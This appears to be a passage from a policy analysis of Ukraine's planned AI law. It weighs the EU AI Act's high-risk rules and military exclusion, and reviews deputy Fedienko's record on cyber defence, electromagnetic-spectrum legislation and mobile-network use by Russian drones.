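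The EU AI Act classes software that evaluates what pupils have learned as high-risk, including when the results are used to steer their education. Mriia's educational path may well fall into this category, and removing the names would not change that, because the category depends on the software's purpose. The ministry would then have to ensure that the system was documented, tested for accuracy and subject to human oversight. At present, deputies have to question officials to find out how it works. A Ukrainian AI law would therefore regulate the ministry that is helping to write it, which is a good reason to give enforcement to an independent body.

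This also weakens Fedorov's case for delay. He observed that Ukraine had no large AI models of its own and no cloud companies on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. That is a reason to give low priority to rules for makers of the largest models, but it has little bearing on high-risk systems, since a school or an employer can do harm with a model that someone else built. Many people in Ukraine also use AI. By the ministry's count, about three million used the AI agent in Diia, the state's app for public services, within a month of its launch in May 2026.

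The economic argument for delay is more serious, though its supporters have not offered much evidence for it. Ferchuk cited "world opinion" that strict rules slow the development of AI products. Kachka linked some of Ukraine's success in digital services to light regulation, whether deliberate or not. But success with online services is not evidence of what would happen if the makers of hiring software had to check it for bias. Supporters of delay have largely got their way in any case, since nobody in the government expects to enforce an AI law before 2028.

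The war could be a reason for Ukraine's AI law to differ from the EU's, because rules written for countries at peace could hold back Ukraine's defence technology industry. A deputy minister told the August session that more than 530 defence technology producers belong to Diia.City, the state's special tax and legal regime for technology companies. Fedorov said that Ukraine had "unique battlefield data" that it could offer the world.

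The AI Act's military exclusion resolves most of this worry. Ukraine could copy the whole Act without restricting AI systems that only its armed forces use, so the war is not a reason to weaken the rules for schools or employers. If deputies want rules for military AI, they will need separate legislation, which would most naturally go to the National Security Committee, where Fedienko sits.

The difficult cases are products and services that span military and civilian use. Ferchuk wants to apply the defence industry's fast product development to "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian buyers. The exclusion does not cover their civilian use. The ministry also plans digital services covering military registration, service and life as a veteran. An AI system that helped decide whether a veteran should receive a state benefit would serve a welfare purpose and would probably count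 as high-risk under the EU's rules.

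## Fedienko's own work and public comments

Fedienko's clearest link to AI regulation is the Platform of Technological Diplomacy of Ukraine, a cross-party group that 16 deputies formed in January 2026. They elected Fedienko as co-chair, along with Pavlo Frolov, also of Servant of the People, and Serhiy Taruta of the Batkivshchyna party. According to dev.ua's *The Verkhovna Rada has created an association that will regulate AI, cyberweapons*, the group will deal with the law on technological and cyber diplomacy, AI and cloud services. The headline overstates the group's powers, because groups of this kind cannot issue regulations.

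The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2026), an American body at Purdue University and the group's partner, describes a wider mandate for the group. This mandate covers "frameworks" for AI and cloud services, export controls, sanctions for cyberattacks, investment in defence technology and keeping sensitive technology away from authoritarian states. The institute does not explain what rules the group wants for AI.

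The plan for the group came from a memorandum that the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy signed on 30 June 2025 with two Ukrainian organisations, the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Association of People's Deputies. Taruta is president of the association, which has over 400 current and former deputies as members. The memorandum provided for a "trusted tech caucus" in parliament and online training for deputies and ministry officials. The institute's announcement quotes Taruta but does not mention Fedienko (Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, 2025).

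Through the Platform, Ukraine joined the Global Trusted Tech Network, a coalition of governments, companies and individuals that the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy launched in 2025. The network has similar parliamentary groups in Israel, Romania and Kenya, and a 17-member board is working on a common standard for trusted technology, according to the institute's *The Global Trusted Tech Network*. The network focuses mainly on who supplies a technology and who gets it, whereas the EU AI Act focuses mainly on how AI systems affect people. A hiring tool from a reputable American company might satisfy the network and still discriminate against women.

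### What the group can do

According to a guide by the Verkhovna Rada's Research Service, parliament takes decisions only by voting in plenary session, and cross-party groups have no right to submit bills. The Platform therefore cannot submit an AI bill in its own name or take the lead on one as a committee does. Its members can sponsor a bill together, propose amendments and lobby their own parties. If all 16 supported a bill, they would need another 210 votes to pass it. Some cross-party groups are far larger. The Verkhovna Rada announced one for constitutional reform in July 2021 with 283 members, enough to pass an ordinary law by themselves.

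The Platform's advantage is that it includes members of two relevant committees. Mykhailo Kriachko chairs the committee drafting the AI bill, Serhii Shtepa is one of his deputy chairs, and Viktoriia Podhorna is a member. Iryna Friz and Serhii Rakhmanin sit with Fedienko on the National Security Committee. The group could be a convenient place to agree on rules for products with both civilian and military uses, which neither committee can easily settle alone, but it is unknown whether its members use it that way.

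Little information about the group's work has come out since January. Two of the institute's officials hosted Frolov in Washington on 6 February, and the institute promised to train Ukrainian lawmakers. The group has no documented AI bill or amendment so far.

### His record on AI

The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy published a statement from each co-chair when it announced the group on 18 February 2026. Taruta promised to "push for robust regulation of AI, cloud services, and cyber tools". Fedienko, who did not mention AI, prioritised "a predictable legal environment for innovation", investment in defence technology and other growing sectors, and international coalitions. He also wanted to keep dual-use technology away from authoritarian states and make cyber aggression "costly and punishable".

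The phrase "predictable legal environment" is too general to show whether Fedienko prefers the ministry's bottom-up approach or an early law. The ministry's approach gives companies years to prepare for binding rules, but a clear law passed early would also be predictable, arguably more so than a roadmap whose dates have slipped.

His role in parliament's formal work on AI is also unclear. Eight deputies signed the draft of Resolution No. 12350, which added AI to the Digital Transformation Committee's remit. When the Rules Committee reviewed the draft in January 2025, its opinion (on the Verkhovna Rada's website) named only Kriachko and listed the rest as "others", so Fedienko may or may not have signed. His membership of the AI bill's working group is also unconfirmed. At the National Security Committee's meeting on 5 June 2026, he spoke at length about the electromagnetic spectrum, and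 nobody raised AI.

It is unconfirmed whether Fedienko has taken a public position on the EU AI Act, the white paper or the bill. His colleagues' views do not establish his. Mykhailo Fedorov was speaking for the ministry when he rejected copying EU acts word for word, and Frolov was giving his own view when he said that Ukraine's wartime experience gave it a chance to shape international rules. Fedienko's views on other technology law are much better documented.

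### Cyber defence

Bill No. 11290 was meant to create a national system for responding to cyberattacks. It covered critical infrastructure and computer systems that hold state data or legally protected information. Fedienko said he supported it because the state had almost no rules for its own cybersecurity. Individual bodies tried to fix their own problems, with patchy results.

When the bill failed on 12 March 2025, Fedienko blamed politics and said deputies had no technical objections. "For five years, the parliament has not understood what cybersecurity and cyber defense are," he told the Kyiv International Cybersecurity Forum, as dev.ua reported. He added that deputies understood land and water, but digital security was "a dark forest" to them. Those five years include his time as deputy chair of the committee responsible for digital policy.

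Fedienko also called the state a "bad manager" of cybersecurity and proposed outsourcing much of the work to private companies, which he considered more systematic. This is compatible with supporting the bill, since a law can set the duties while contractors do the work. But a state that manages cybersecurity badly may also be bad at choosing and supervising contractors, and some of the systems hold restricted information. Deputies passed the bill soon afterwards.

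Fedienko also backed bill No. 12349, which would create Cyber Forces within the Armed Forces. Ukraine's cybersecurity strategy already called for such forces, but Fedienko said the government had failed to submit the necessary legislation under the previous strategy. A working group of the National Security Committee therefore wrote the bill with the Defence Ministry, the General Staff, the security and intelligence services and other agencies. Under the bill, civilians with useful skills could serve as "cyber reservists" for limited periods without becoming soldiers.

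Fedienko's argument was about deterrence. He told Ukrinform that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and must develop "alternative instruments" for a conflict in cyberspace that does not end when the fighting stops. He pointed out that NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of warfare in 2016, and claimed that cyberattacks had been put on a par with nuclear weapons as a means of deterrence. The second claim does not follow from the first. Nuclear weapons deter because everyone knows roughly what they would do, but an army usually has to keep its best cyber weapons secret.

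Fedienko's committee backed the bill. When he spoke to Ukrinform, parliament's lawyers and experts still had to comment on it, and he thought it was too early to say it would pass soon. Whether it has since passed is unconfirmed.

### The electromagnetic spectrum bill

Fedienko and other deputies registered bill No. 13140 on 28 March 2025. Ukrainian law regulates radio frequencies, but Fedienko told the National Security Committee in June 2026 that the rest of the electromagnetic spectrum, from infrared and visible light to gamma rays, was in a "legislative vacuum". Petro Yatsuk, who helped draft the bill, added that the law allowed the defence forces to act only in the radio part of the spectrum, and only to protect themselves. He said the law did not even contain the concept of jamming an enemy.

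The bill would give the forces a legal basis for "electromagnetic warfare" across the whole spectrum. According to Yatsuk, the law now covers frequencies from 8 kilohertz to 3 terahertz. The bill would extend this range down to zero and up to 3 × 10^24 hertz, which would include, for example, a laser that blinds a drone's camera. It would also align Ukrainian military terms with NATO's while avoiding English loanwords. Fedienko wanted terms that everyone "from soldier to general" could understand.

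Fedienko drew on the Constitution, which requires parliament to set by law the principles for using natural resources. He counted the spectrum as one of these resources and said parliament must not leave it to officials or departmental documents. The practical urgency is less obvious, since Ukrainian forces have been jamming Russian drones throughout the war despite the gap in the law. Fedienko accepted that the bill was "most likely" one for the future, but thought parliament should already be passing such laws.

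The bill drew objections from several directions:

- **Parliament's Main Scientific and Expert Department** criticised it in an opinion of 5 September 2025. In a letter published by the Verkhovna Rada, Fedienko replied that the comments had real substance but relied on NATO documents more than ten years old, many of which the alliance had since revised.
- **The Digital Transformation Committee** objected that its terms did not match EU law. Yatsuk answered that the EU's terms would stay in the law on electronic communications, and that civilian EU documents could not be expected to contain new military concepts.
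- **The General Staff** supported a first reading on condition that the sponsors took account of its comments from April 2025. It wanted clearer definitions of the main terms and changes to the rules on permits for importing devices that emit radiation.

Deputies on his own committee asked harder questions. Friz wanted to know which countries had already put the concept into law. Fedienko cited American military strategies, including one from 2020, but Roman Kostenko, another member, objected that Ukraine was passing a law, not a strategy. According to the Verkhovna Rada's transcript, Yatsuk eventually named France as the only country with a law. He had also cited a comparison of NATO members by parliament's Research Service, dated 14 April 2025, more than two weeks after the deputies registered the bill. The comparison could have helped them defend the text, but it came too late to shape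 the original draft.

Fedir Venislavskyi supported the bill. He said Ukraine hardly ever tested new weapons for resistance to electromagnetic attack, and asked for compulsory tests to be added at second reading. In his view, a cheap way to disable electronics could defeat small attack drones and bring tanks back to the battlefield.

The committee recommended the bill for a first reading, with 13 votes in favour and none against, and chose Fedienko to present it to the chamber. He promised that the working group would consider every proposal from the ministries and parties and accept as many as possible. When he apologised afterwards for the scientific vocabulary, Kostenko replied that "we simply trust you". Friz asked him for a separate presentation that her party could follow. The exchange supports his complaint that deputies find technical law difficult, though it suggests that a trusted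 specialist can get a bill through committee without much scrutiny of the details. It is unconfirmed whether the full parliament has voted on the bill.

### SIM cards in Russian drones

In mid-2025 Fedienko wrote on Facebook that Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, "live" inside Ukrainian mobile networks as they fly over the country. He said they could use ordinary SIM cards, built-in eSIMs or software-only SIMs, and could navigate with help from the phone network, so they would not need expensive anti-jamming antennas. He was not sure this was true, but said it would explain why Russian operators switch off their networks during air raids.

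Fedienko wrote that his committee had long been working on the problem, but that "not all mobile operators are cooperating" in finding ways to keep the drones off their networks. Komersant's *People's deputies against drones* (2025) reported that deputies were considering legislative measures, including a shutdown of mobile networks during attacks. In the passages it quoted from his post, Fedienko supported restricting the drones' access to the networks but did not call for a shutdown.

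The Economist had reported that AI guided the newest Shahed drones and that operators controlled them through Telegram bots. Serhiy "Flash", a Ukrainian military radio specialist, rejected both claims. He said that the drones carried trackers, which sent their position, speed and altitude to a Telegram bot over mobile networks, but that nobody steered them that way. He said they still navigated by satellite, and that jamming worked less well because Russia was fitting antennas with 8 to 12 elements. Andriy Kovalenko, who heads a government centre against disinformation, disagreed with him about remote control, saying that Russia had been using cameras to steer some Shaheds remotely since the previous year.

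Fedienko's comments were more careful than the headlines. He described the internet link mainly as a channel for sending information to a drone or receiving data from it, and Flash's account is close to the part about receiving data. Flash's evidence counts against Fedienko's suggestion that the drones could do without special antennas. Flash also said that Ukraine was already keeping Shaheds off its networks, which is hard to reconcile with Fedienko's complaint about the operators unless some were doing much more than others.

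Some people had suggested selling SIM cards only to buyers who showed a passport, but Flash called this nonsense because Russia could buy a thousand cards in the names of people in occupied territory. Russian SIM cards also turn up in the wreckage. Shutting down mobile networks would be more thorough, but it would cut people off from calls and phone alerts during an air raid. Komersant reported no decision.

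### How this might carry over to AI

None of these cases involved rules for AI, so how Fedienko would regulate it can only be inferred from them. They suggest that he prefers statutes to official guidance and is willing to legislate before a technology is widespread. That would make him quicker to legislate than the ministry, which chose to spend years on voluntary tools. But bill No. 13140 mainly gives the armed forces a legal basis for what they want to do, while an AI law would impose duties on companies, so a deputy could easily want to pass the bill early and still prefer to delay an AI law.

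Fedienko and the ministry seem to share a low opinion of the state's ability to supervise technology. The ministry responded by delaying the law and bringing private experts into its sandbox. Fedienko favored outsourcing in cybersecurity, and the same approach to AI might mean a binding law under which private auditors checked hiring software for bias. The EU AI Act gives independent bodies a role in checking some high-risk systems, but it also requires a public authority to supervise the market, so Ukraine would still have to pay for a regulator.

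Fedienko comes from the internet industry, but technology companies cannot rely on him as an ally. In 2017, as head of the Ukrainian Internet Association, he argued that providers could not fully carry out a ban the state had imposed for security reasons. In 2025, he criticised mobile operators for not doing enough for security. The change may only reflect his new job and a much larger war, but it suggests he would put defence needs ahead of a company's convenience.

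His choice of foreign regulatory models may matter more. On radio spectrum, he followed the US and NATO, and continued when another committee said that his terms did not match EU law. He could do the same with purely military AI, which the EU AI Act excludes. But he would also have to deal with the EU's rules for a drone-navigation system that its maker also sells to farmers.
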